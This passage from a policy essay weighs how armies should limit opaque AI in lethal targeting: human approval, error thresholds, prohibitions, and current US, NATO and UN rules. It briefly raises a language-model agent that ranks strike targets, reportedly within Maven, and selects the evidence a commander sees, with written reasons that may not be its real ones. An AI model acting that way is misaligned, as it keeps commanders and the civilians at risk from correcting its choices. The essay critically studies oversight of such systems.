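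The most natural objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with a story about a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She made the final decision, but the officer's choice of evidence mainly explains the mistake. A commander who reasons only about what an agent has selected is in the same position.

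The story is persuasive as long as the prosecutor has no other way to learn of the alibi. If she could have asked the suspect where he was but didn't, her failure is also part of the explanation. Davidovic's conclusion therefore depends on whether the approver can obtain evidence that the agent didn't choose, and an army has some control over that.

People also lost crucial evidence before agents existed. At Minab, a missing connection between two computer systems kept the analyst's note from the people who needed it, and an agent that searched both systems might have found it. But with the older process, investigators could discover afterwards where the note had gone. An agent might set aside thousands of documents in a day, and its written reasons might not be the real ones, in which case opacity would hide both the mistake and the reasons for it.

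#### Why Davidovic doesn't propose a ban

Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. But she calls a ban unrealistic, because businesses already use similar agents widely and defence ministries are investing in them. These reasons suggest that states wouldn't agree to a ban, but she leaves open whether they should. Commercial use is fairly weak evidence that states would refuse, since industry uses large quantities of chlorine and states still prohibited it as a weapon, although inspectors would find software much harder to detect.

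She recommends that governments stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, because there it is "window dressing" that distracts from better measures. She wants new testing methods, oversight that includes some rules the language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. This is sensible advice about agents that nobody can supervise. For a scoring system like the city's, though, an army could instead create the conditions for meaningful approval.

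### What real deliberation would require

The commander needs enough time to change her mind. How much time depends on the target, because there is less to check about a tank in an empty field than about a man in an apartment building. A minimum review time would prevent approvals like B.'s, but an officer who sees only the system's score could spend an hour on it without learning more about the target.

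She therefore also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system she is checking. For Minab, a recent satellite image would probably have been enough. A second database wouldn't help if it copied its entries from the first. Ideally, she would form her own view before seeing the score, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants did before seeing any advice.

An officer who reviews targets must be free to refuse them. +972's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. If an officer has to justify every refusal but no approvals, she will probably approve nearly everything. The army could instead ask for a written reason to strike, and let any reviewer halt a strike without penalty until someone else has examined the case.

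Finally, the army should record refusals and check whether they were right. If about 10% of a list of 1,000 names is wrong and reviewers refuse none of them, they have approved about 100 mistakes. Frequent refusals don't prove good judgement, so the army could secretly add the files of known civilians to the queue, with a safeguard to prevent strikes on them. If a reviewer approved all 20 such files, the army could be fairly sure that she catches fewer than 15% of the errors she sees.

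Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would give the army a reason to learn from the record before it carries out another thousand strikes.

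#### Would this give up the advantage of speed?

Armies adopt these systems largely to make decisions faster. According to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, Joseph Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls this a paradox because verifying the output means slowing down. Slowing down can have serious consequences. A missile launcher may fire before the review is finished, and a bomb-maker left alive overnight may kill more people the next day than the strike would have. The army may also lose soldiers to an enemy that acts without deliberating.

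But an army can often strike quickly even if it takes its time reviewing targets. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which required hitting many targets at almost the same time, but not choosing them at the last minute. The school had been in Minab for years, so someone could have examined the site a month earlier without delaying the attack. Officials said the shortage of time came from the administration's demand, in the last days of February, for an overwhelming assault.

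Software also saves labour that an army could use for reviews. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, 20 people in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the other 1,980 worked eight-hour shifts as reviewers, they could spend three person-hours on each of 5,280 targets a day. Not all of them would be qualified, but an army that uses Maven and still has no time for reviews has probably chosen to use the saved labour for something else, such as more strikes, or to reduce its staff.

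More strikes don't necessarily bring victory either. American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran within a month, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for military victory.

Speed matters most for targets that may soon disappear, such as a launcher that will move in ten minutes. The man in the city sleeps in the same building most nights, so checking his file for another day would usually do little harm. Across a list of 900 fighters, however, a day's delay will sometimes allow an attack that an immediate strike would have prevented. The army has to compare the number of people who would die in such attacks with the number of civilians a day of checking would save. It can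 estimate the second number only if it has recorded the mistakes its reviewers catch.

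## Should limits be technical thresholds, prohibitions or both?

An army can limit its use of opaque systems by setting technical thresholds, such as a maximum error rate, and using any system that meets them. It can also prohibit certain uses no matter how well a system performs in tests. Much of the disagreement is about which uses to prohibit and who should set the thresholds for the rest.

### What thresholds can measure

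The most familiar threshold is an error rate, but "1%" can mean different things. If the army allows its software to flag at most 1% of civilians, the software could still produce the list from the earlier example, with 990 civilians and 900 fighters. If the army instead requires that civilians make up at most 1% of the list, the software can flag only nine civilians along with the 900 fighters, so this rule is 110 times as strict. The army also needs a limit on missed fighters, because software could otherwise avoid flagging civilians by flagging no one at all.

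Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, and an army can require this confidence to be calibrated. If a network labels 1,000 vehicles "tank, 90%", about 900 of them should be tanks. A commander could then treat a label of 60% as a reason to look again. But calibration isn't enough by itself. If 1% of the adults in a district are fighters, a program that gives every adult a 1% chance of being a fighter is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it can't distinguish fighters from anyone else.

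Calibration can also fail in new conditions, as it seems to have done when Shaya's radar network confidently named the wrong vehicles. An army can therefore require a system to detect conditions unlike those in its training data. Testers might show it 1,000 images of unfamiliar terrain and 1,000 ordinary images, and require it to flag at least 950 of the unfamiliar ones and no more than 50 of the ordinary ones. But testers can only try the kinds of unfamiliar conditions they think of, and the enemy will look for others.

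When a system can't answer reliably, it should abstain, which usually means passing the case to a person. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 50 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 40 of the errors, it makes only 10 errors on the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. Someone then has to classify the 200 vehicles, so the army also needs to limit how often the system abstains. A weapon out of radio range can't pass the case to anyone, so abstaining has to mean not firing.

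An army can set a minimum score for a weapon's explanations on tests with planted hints, like those researchers gave to language models. It can also test the crew by asking them to predict what the weapon will do in 100 new situations. A crew could pass that test without knowing anything about the weapon's neural network.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the best-known standard, that a robot should follow the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do. He thought robots might eventually do better, since they don't kill out of fear or revenge, and he supported a moratorium until they met the standard. The standard is a reasonable starting point, because nobody demands perfection from soldiers. But armies rarely know how often their soldiers misidentify people, and the rate must differ between a rested sniper and an exhausted conscript. The standard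 could also permit a machine that often kills civilians, if the army's own soldiers do too.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest rating each use of a weapon by the severity and likelihood of the harm it could do. They adapt a method from climate science. Assessors consider the hazard, such as the size of the warhead, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what safeguards exist, such as a remote shutdown. They then look up the rating in a table like this one:

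| Severity of harm | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Blanchard and colleagues offer the table as an illustration, and armies should not use it as it stands, because it rates a 19% chance of serious harm as negligible. The rating also depends on what the assessors count as one use. Suppose each strike has a 1% chance of killing the wrong person, and we class that as a major harm. The table rates the risk from one strike as low. Over 100 strikes with the same software, the chance of at least one wrongful death is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the table rates the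 risk as extreme.

The method usefully adjusts for how much the assessors know. If they think a harm is less than 20% likely but have only weak evidence, they can treat it like a harm that strong evidence shows to be 20–40% likely. A serious harm would then move from negligible to high. An opaque system would often warrant this adjustment, because people have little evidence about it besides test results.

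The assessors still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. For this, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

(damage to a principle × value of the principle) ÷ (importance of a competing interest × value of that interest).

A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours using the weapon. Suppose a drone's damage to the principle of distinction is 4, its importance for national security is 2, and a government assigns distinction and national security a value of 1 each. The result is 2, which favours protecting civilians. If the government raises the value of national security to 4, the result falls to 0.5, which favours using the drone. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply values because states haven't agreed on any and the numbers could seem arbitrary. They want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and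 humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to a global community.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave more to governments and AI researchers. They propose a voluntary consortium of states that would set standards for testing AI weapons and revise those standards as the technology changes. Each government would test its own weapons, and the consortium could coordinate audits. The consortium would probably produce better tests than a treaty that nobody can update, but the proposal gives no obvious role to the people who live where the weapons will be used.

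Their absence matters because choosing a number is a moral decision. Engineers can find out that a system wrongly flags one civilian in 1,000, but not whether that is few enough. A stricter limit protects families in the city but lets more fighters escape, which increases the risk to the army's soldiers and to anyone the fighters attack. Whoever sets the limit decides how to divide the danger among these groups.

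### Why thresholds are not enough

A threshold can't protect people if nobody can check whether a system meets it. To show that civilians make up no more than 1% of the list, the army would need to run the software on about 33,000 known civilians without flagging any of them, and it has no practical way to assemble such a group.

A threshold also can't remove an ethical problem that has nothing to do with accuracy. If the army owes the taxi driver's brother a reason for the killing, it owes him that reason whether the software is wrong once in 100 cases or once in 10,000. A lower error rate means fewer families in his position, which is a great benefit, but it doesn't help the commander give him that reason.

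Armies can also change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender when it ran out of targets. Officers can break a prohibition too, but not by changing a setting.

### Why not prohibit opaque systems altogether?

A ban on all opaque military systems would go much too far. It would cover software that translates documents, sorts drone footage or helps find survivors under rubble, because virtually all models that learn from large datasets are opaque. It might even increase civilian deaths, for example by removing a network that recognises ambulances.

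A ban on unpredictable weapons would be narrower, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree. Applying the ban would therefore require a threshold for how predictable a weapon must be. They add that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do hardly any damage.

### Prohibit some functions and test the rest

A combined rule avoids most of these problems by looking first at what a system does and only then at how well it does it. One version would be:

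1. An opaque system may not supply the decisive evidence for attacking a person, or decide how many civilian lives a military gain is worth. No test result lifts this prohibition.
2. For any other use, the system must meet thresholds for the errors that matter in that use, under realistic conditions.
3. If the army can't find out whether the system meets them, it may not use the system.

The third part puts the burden of proof on the army. Without it, the hardest systems to test would be the easiest to approve.

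Simmons-Edler and colleagues also combine prohibitions with thresholds, but they prohibit different things. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. Every other AI system that helps select targets or apply force, including software that only gives advice, would have to pass realistic tests. They put performance ahead of interpretability because nobody has good standards for interpreting complex models. Under their scheme, an army could use an opaque system's list of people to kill if the list was accurate enough. This is consistent with the view that opacity has only derivative costs.

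#### The Red Cross proposal

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty that combines two prohibitions on autonomous weapons. One would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain what the weapons will do. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people.

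The case against targeting people rests on how quickly their legal status can change. A soldier who lays down his rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoot. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, while one who steals them for the enemy loses it. A weapon that compares people with a general profile can't reliably tell these cases apart, and whoever activated it doesn't know whom it will find.

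The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons under strict conditions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make. People would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off or, where that isn't feasible, the weapons would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. These limits on where and how armies use a weapon also make its performance easier to test, because testers have fewer situations to cover.

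The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes these rules as in line with current military practice. Armies mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and ships, and a person nearly always supervises them. But the ICRC (2026) warns that armies have begun to loosen these constraints, and that swarms and the use of AI in targeting add to the danger.

The ICRC thinks that weapons with machine learning are likely to count as unpredictable, and compares using an opaque weapon to "blind firing". The comparison suits unpredictable weapons better than opaque ones. A gunner who fires blind doesn't know what he will hit, but the crew of a well-tested weapon may know this very well without knowing how its neural network works. The ICRC partly allows for this by saying that users must understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects, including the risk of error. A crew could learn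 all of that about some opaque weapons.

A more serious gap is that the proposal doesn't cover decision-support systems. The treaty wouldn't apply to the software behind the list of names in the city, because a commander approves each strike, even though that software matches people against a profile in the way the ICRC objects to.

### What lasers and landmines teach

In 1995, states prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ICRC counts this ban among the most successful weapons treaties, along with an 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets, because states agreed to each before any army had fielded the weapon. The 1995 ban covers a use of lasers rather than the technology, so armies could keep developing lasers to destroy equipment.

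States first tried technical limits on landmines. Rules from 1980 and 1996 required armies to fence and monitor minefields and limited how long mines could stay active. Most states decided that these rules didn't protect civilians enough, and in 1997 they banned mines set off by a person, but not mines designed for use against vehicles. The ICRC regards both kinds as simple autonomous weapons, so this history supports its view that autonomous weapons that target people should be prohibited.

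The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is closest to the combined rule. It bans most of these weapons but exempts those that meet a list of technical conditions. An exempt weapon must carry fewer than ten small bombs, and each bomb must detect and attack a single object and be able to destroy or deactivate itself.

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, doubt that such precedents apply. Inspectors can find and count landmines, but an autonomous weapon might be an ordinary aircraft with different software, and much of that software has civilian uses. They are right that this would make a ban on autonomy very hard to verify. A ban on a use is somewhat easier to verify, because investigators can ask an army what evidence it had for attacking a particular man without first establishing what software it owned, though they may have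 to wait for a leak or a trial to get an answer.

### Applying the combined rule to four systems

A warship's missile interceptor has seconds to react. The prohibition doesn't apply to it, because it attacks objects that are military by nature, usually over open sea, and so doesn't choose people to kill or weigh civilian lives. Its worst likely error is shooting down an aircraft with people on board, as the Patriot system did in 2003. The navy could require the interceptor to fire only at objects that behave in ways no airliner does, such as flying towards the ship a few metres above the waves. It could then test how often friendly aircraft and unusual civilian flights meet that description. Near a port or an airport, where debris or a missed shot could kill people on the ground, the crew should switch off the automatic mode.

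A drone operator might pick out an enemy vehicle on a screen and then lose contact because the enemy jams the radio, leaving a learned model to steer the drone through the last kilometre. The ICRC doesn't count this as an autonomous weapon if the model only follows a target that a person has chosen. The operator also knows why she chose the vehicle, so opacity in the steering doesn't obscure her reasons. The important threshold is how often the drone switches to another vehicle. If it does so in two of 100 trials with similar trucks nearby, the army might use it on an empty road but not in traffic. The drone should also abort if it loses the vehicle. A drone that looked for a replacement would be choosing its own target, and if it looked for the kind of truck that soldiers borrow from civilians, it could easily hit a family fleeing the fighting.

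The city's list of individuals fails the first part of the rule if the army bombs people because of their scores. Improving the software wouldn't change that. The army could still use the scores to decide whom to investigate, as long as it attacked only when analysts found evidence that would justify the attack without the score. The army would need thresholds for this use too, since surveillance also harms people, and a list of mostly civilians would waste the analysts' time.

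A language-model agent that ranks targets, as Claude reportedly does within Maven, is the hardest of the four. If the army has 200 possible targets and can strike only 50, the ranking largely determines who dies. It also implies an estimate of each strike's military advantage, which someone then has to weigh against civilian lives. And if the agent selects the evidence, as Davidovic fears, the commander can't easily correct the ranking. The combined rule would therefore keep people in charge of the ranking wherever civilians are at risk.

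The same agent could safely be used to look for reasons not to strike. Testers could hide 100 documents like the analyst's note about the school in Minab and count how many the agent finds. If it found 90, it would be worth using, provided that staff knew it had missed ten and kept looking themselves. An army can tolerate far more false alarms from software that can only pause a strike than from software that proposes one, because a mistaken pause usually just causes a delay.

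### Five deaths or eight?

The hardest case for the combined rule is an opaque system that is clearly safer. Suppose that for every 100 strikes on individuals, an opaque system kills five civilians and a transparent one kills eight. Both find the same number of fighters, and the army knows these figures for certain. If the army obeys the prohibition and uses the transparent system, three more civilians die for every 100 strikes.

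An absolutist thinks some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the results. On this view, if killing people for reasons nobody can give wrongs them, the army must not use the opaque system, even to save three lives. If the army instead made 60 strikes with the transparent system rather than 100, it would kill 4.8 civilians on average, slightly fewer than with 100 opaque strikes, though many more fighters would escape. But the people this prohibition is supposed to respect might well reject it. Nobody in the city knows whether they will be killed, and for the same number of strikes, everyone is safer with the opaque system as long as the risks are spread in roughly the same way.

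A threshold deontologist believes an act can be wrong even if it has better results, but only until the stakes become high enough. She might refuse to torture one person to save two others but not to save a million. Her threshold is a moral one, unrelated to error rates. She has to say how many lives saved would outweigh an incomplete explanation, and any exact number will look arbitrary. Still, an incomplete explanation is a much smaller wrong than torture, so her threshold should be fairly low, and she could reasonably decide that saving three lives in every 100 strikes exceeds it.

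Someone who judges by rules asks which rule would have the best results if armies generally followed it. Suppose armies believe that their opaque systems kill five civilians per 100 strikes, but the true figure is 12 whenever they are mistaken. If armies are right in a proportion p of cases, their opaque systems kill an average of 5p + 12(1 − p) civilians per 100 strikes. This is less than the eight killed under a prohibition only if p is more than 4/7, or about 57%. If armies are right only half the time, the average is 8.5, and a firm prohibition saves lives.

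Armies would often struggle to know whether they were right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between five and eight civilian deaths per 100 strikes, an army would need the results of about 1,000 strikes with each system, even if no strike killed more than one civilian. Those strikes would kill about 130 civilians in total. The army could test the systems on old files instead, but only if it knew which people in them were civilians.

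So if the figures were certain, and the army had no other option, the opaque system would be the better choice. The case for the prohibition depends on how rarely an army can be certain, and on its temptation to believe good news about its own weapons. But an army can usually let the transparent system propose targets and the opaque one object to them. Suppose the opaque system objects to half of the transparent system's mistakes. Four civilians would then die per 100 proposed strikes, and the commander could give a reason for every attack. The army would lose some fighters to mistaken objections, but it would spare more civilians than with either system alone, without breaking the rule.

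### The case for a full ban

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, would go further than the ICRC. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she argues that even the programmers of a learning weapon can't foresee whom it will kill. An army might send it to attack members of Islamic State, but it might learn to attack protesters in Iran, whom the government there also calls terrorists. It might even start a war. She thinks that existing law already prohibits such weapons, because that law derives from moral principles governments can't change, and that an express ban would help people understand this.

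Her example depends on a weapon that keeps learning in the field and whose learning can override its original limits. An army could ban that combination and still use a network with fixed weights, inside boundaries that engineers write in ordinary code. Such a network might misidentify people, but it wouldn't learn to target a new enemy.

O'Connell also argues that a machine has no conscience, and she thinks that even a person who makes a bad decision to kill shows more respect for the victim's dignity than a machine could. This argument doesn't depend on unpredictability, so like the other objections from dignity, it would apply to a transparent weapon too. She endorses a standard under which a person must understand the specific attack, notice unexpected changes, be able to stop it, and have time to think about its significance. That standard describes well what the people in the apartment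 building are owed. But an interceptor's crew can't meet it, and an incoming missile has no dignity to respect. If the ban covered interceptors, it would endanger sailors without benefiting anyone.

### Would a ban backfire?

Galliott and colleagues think a ban on autonomous weapons would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. They argue that it would delay weapons that might spare civilians and stop the research that could show which systems people can trust. Because states define autonomy so differently, they argue, a ban would cover either almost everything or almost nothing, and would encourage states to develop weapons in secret. They also think it would discourage responsible contractors while militias carried on. They prefer ethical principles for the design of each system.

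The argument about definitions is the strongest, and it is a good reason to prohibit particular functions instead of autonomy in general. The argument about saving civilians depends on the weapons being more accurate than soldiers, which armies have found hard to test. Galliott and colleagues also trust democratic armies to test new weapons thoroughly before adopting them. The American audit of military AI projects gives reason to doubt that they will, and principles without prohibitions would depend heavily on the diligence of the officials it surveyed.

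Wood and Rebera take a position between a ban and a set of principles. They think a commander should not use an opaque system by default. They allow exceptions when she would otherwise exhaust her judgement, or when the system clearly improves results, makes a process more efficient or saves resources. If she knows little about the system, she should learn more or set tight limits on where and when it operates. Superiors should withhold such systems altogether from commanders who lack the honesty or self-knowledge to use them well.

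A default like this is more flexible than a prohibition and could work well for interceptors. But the exception for efficiency could cover most uses, because armies buy this software largely to save time and staff. It could have covered the Israeli officers who approved names in 20 seconds, since their process was efficient. The default also leaves the decision to a wartime commander, who has strong reasons to find that an exception applies.

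### What if the enemy does not comply?

Any limit may put an army at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignores it. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, but some of the countries whose conduct matters most did not join them. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the five that voted against, and that China abstained.

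The worry that an enemy won't follow the same rules can weaken a treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine ban in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the ban. When Lithuania was preparing to leave, the speaker of its parliament said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions", according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. Ukraine is still a party but has used mines again. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty during the Russian invasion.

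The ICRC nonetheless credits the ban with a vast decrease in the number of victims, and Yeni Şafak's *Landmines, war remnants kill or injure nearly 7,000 in 2025* (2026) reports that 162 countries remain bound by it. But the same article reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020. Myanmar, which never joined the ban, had the most casualties for the third year running.

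O'Connell replies that a state that breaks a ban is breaking the law, and that this doesn't permit other states to do the same. The law of war already works this way in many respects. For example, an army may not shoot prisoners even if its enemy does. This is a good moral answer, but it won't persuade a government that expects to lose a war by complying.

Such a government is more likely to keep a promise that requires it to give up little. Armies value mines because they help to defend long borders, and they would value interceptors and self-guiding drones for similar reasons, so states would probably abandon a ban on interceptors and drones when they felt most threatened. The combined rule lets armies keep both. It would most restrict an army that hunts individual fighters in a city, which would have to find better evidence or strike fewer people. Even there, the enemy's willingness to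 break the rules doesn't improve the army's evidence about a particular man or weaken his neighbours' claim to protection.

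## Which rules limit opaque systems today?

Under the combined rule, the army in the city could not bomb people because of their scores. As far as public documents show, no major military policy or international agreement prevents an army from doing so today. The general law of war applies to every strike, and Kwik and van Engers think its duties may rule out a fully opaque weapon, but that is their interpretation of how existing law applies to new software.

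Several newer rules deal with AI directly. To see whether one would limit the commander's use of the list, we need to know whether it mentions opacity or explanation, whether it prohibits anything or only prescribes a process, and whether it covers only weapons or also software that recommends targets.

### The American directive

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is also one of the few such rules to mention explanation, requiring weapons to have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

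Read strictly, the clause would exclude most neural networks, since even their developers can't explain particular outputs. But a contractor could argue that it requires people to explain the technology, not each output, and that describing how the network learns is enough. The word "appropriate" also lets officials decide how much explanation a weapon needs, depending on what could happen if it attacked the wrong target or an intruder interfered with it. The directive therefore seems to treat opacity as a derivative cost. If tests could prove that a weapon would never attack the wrong target, officials would have little reason under the clause to demand an explanation.

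Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. They check, among other things, that people can exercise judgement over the weapon, that its developers have tested it realistically, that lawyers have reviewed it and that trained operators can readily understand it. Neither checklist mentions explainability by name, though both refer to the department's ethical principles for AI, which include traceability. A weapon needs a new review if developers substantially change its algorithms, which is a useful rule for models that they often retrain. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt.

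These requirements are all procedural. When the Pentagon released the directive, Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled the policy, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive also sets no maximum error rate, although it makes one official responsible for research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

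Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how an army uses the weapon. That is reasonable for an interceptor's crew, who can't deliberate about each incoming missile, but less reassuring for the people in the apartment building, because an officer who approves a name as a target in 20 seconds can also call her level of judgement appropriate.

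#### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapons. The city's software runs on a server and produces a list of names, so the directive probably does not cover it, however many people die because of the list. If engineers put a similar network in an armed drone to point out possible targets to an operator, the directive would cover the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. But senior officials would not have to review it as long as the operator chose each target.

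An operator can also choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones that is sent to attack such a formation but arrives after the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it isn't clear that a person has still chosen what they attack. With an opaque network, it might also be impossible to find out why a drone identified a tank under some trees as part of the original formation.

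The directive is even less clear about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Just Security points out that the directive's definitions still start from the individual weapon, while autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons.

### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up the adoption of weapons, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

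The deadline was 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027, and plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

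The memorandum itself has a much wider scope than the directive. It covers all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt, including the kind of software that produced the list in the city. It requires this AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

- A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A robust system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions.
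- People can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable system so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- People can monitor the operation and outcomes of a controllable system and correct it when necessary.

The memorandum never mentions explanation, and an opaque system could in principle have all four qualities. Suppose the city's software is right 99 times in 100 and stays accurate when fighters change their phones. Suppose also that engineers can retrain it to look for bomb-makers, and that analysts can watch its results and switch it off. It would meet the standard even though nobody could explain why it gave a man a score of 94.

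The robustness requirement might exclude more systems than it seems to. Shaya's radar networks would fail it because they did well on familiar terrain and badly elsewhere. But the memorandum sets no figure for how robust a system must be, and the officials who will choose the tests are under orders to adopt AI faster.

### Targeting doctrine and the defence bill

The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, is more relevant to the city than the directive is, because it governs how staff choose targets with any kind of software. According to Bloomberg's story on NDTV, the unpublished text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

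The doctrine also warns staff not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It says reliance on AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide those guidelines. None of the passages Bloomberg quotes mentions explanation or prohibits any particular use of AI.

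Congress may add firmer requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, require people to be able to supervise and stop the systems it covers, and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also require records of each system's target-selection data and logic.

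If the system is a neural network, its "logic" may be millions of weights. An army could comply by saving a copy of the network, which would help investigators but give the commander no information before the strike. The bill may be meant to require something more demanding, such as a record of which evidence raised a man's score, but then it would also need to specify how faithful that record must be.

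The draft's one outright prohibition would stop AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, whether the system is transparent or opaque. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left that out.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to use the technology as much as possible. The Pentagon office that would check whether systems work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and a requirement for realistic tests won't achieve much if the office has hardly anyone to run them.

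The House committee's version of the bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final bill's contents as undecided.

### Britain and NATO

Some of America's allies have principles that apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision-support systems too. One NATO principle is that AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Britain's 2024 directive on military AI, JSP 936, implements a set of ethical principles, including one that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

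These principles mention understanding, and they would apply to the list in the city, which the American directive probably doesn't cover. But "appropriately", like "appropriate" in the American text, leaves open how much understanding is enough. If the commander knows that the list is right 99 times in 100, and that it is less accurate for people who have lent their phones to relatives, an army could claim that she understands it well enough. Critics could reply that she doesn't understand the output, since she can't say why this man is on the list.

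### The United Nations text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty they had earlier extended to ban blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement. In a CCW (2025) working paper, supporters describe a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

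The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets and the area, duration and number of attacks, and take measures against automation bias. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning in the field unless a person intervenes.

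The draft is weaker on opacity. It says states should use tests and training to ensure that the people in charge understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and that its controls and displays should be understandable. An army could meet these provisions with an opaque network, because the crew would need to know what the weapon will do but not why.

An earlier draft went further, requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) quotes this clause, which was later deleted. Human Rights Watch wanted it restored because it thinks people can't have meaningful control without these qualities.

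#### What should be explainable?

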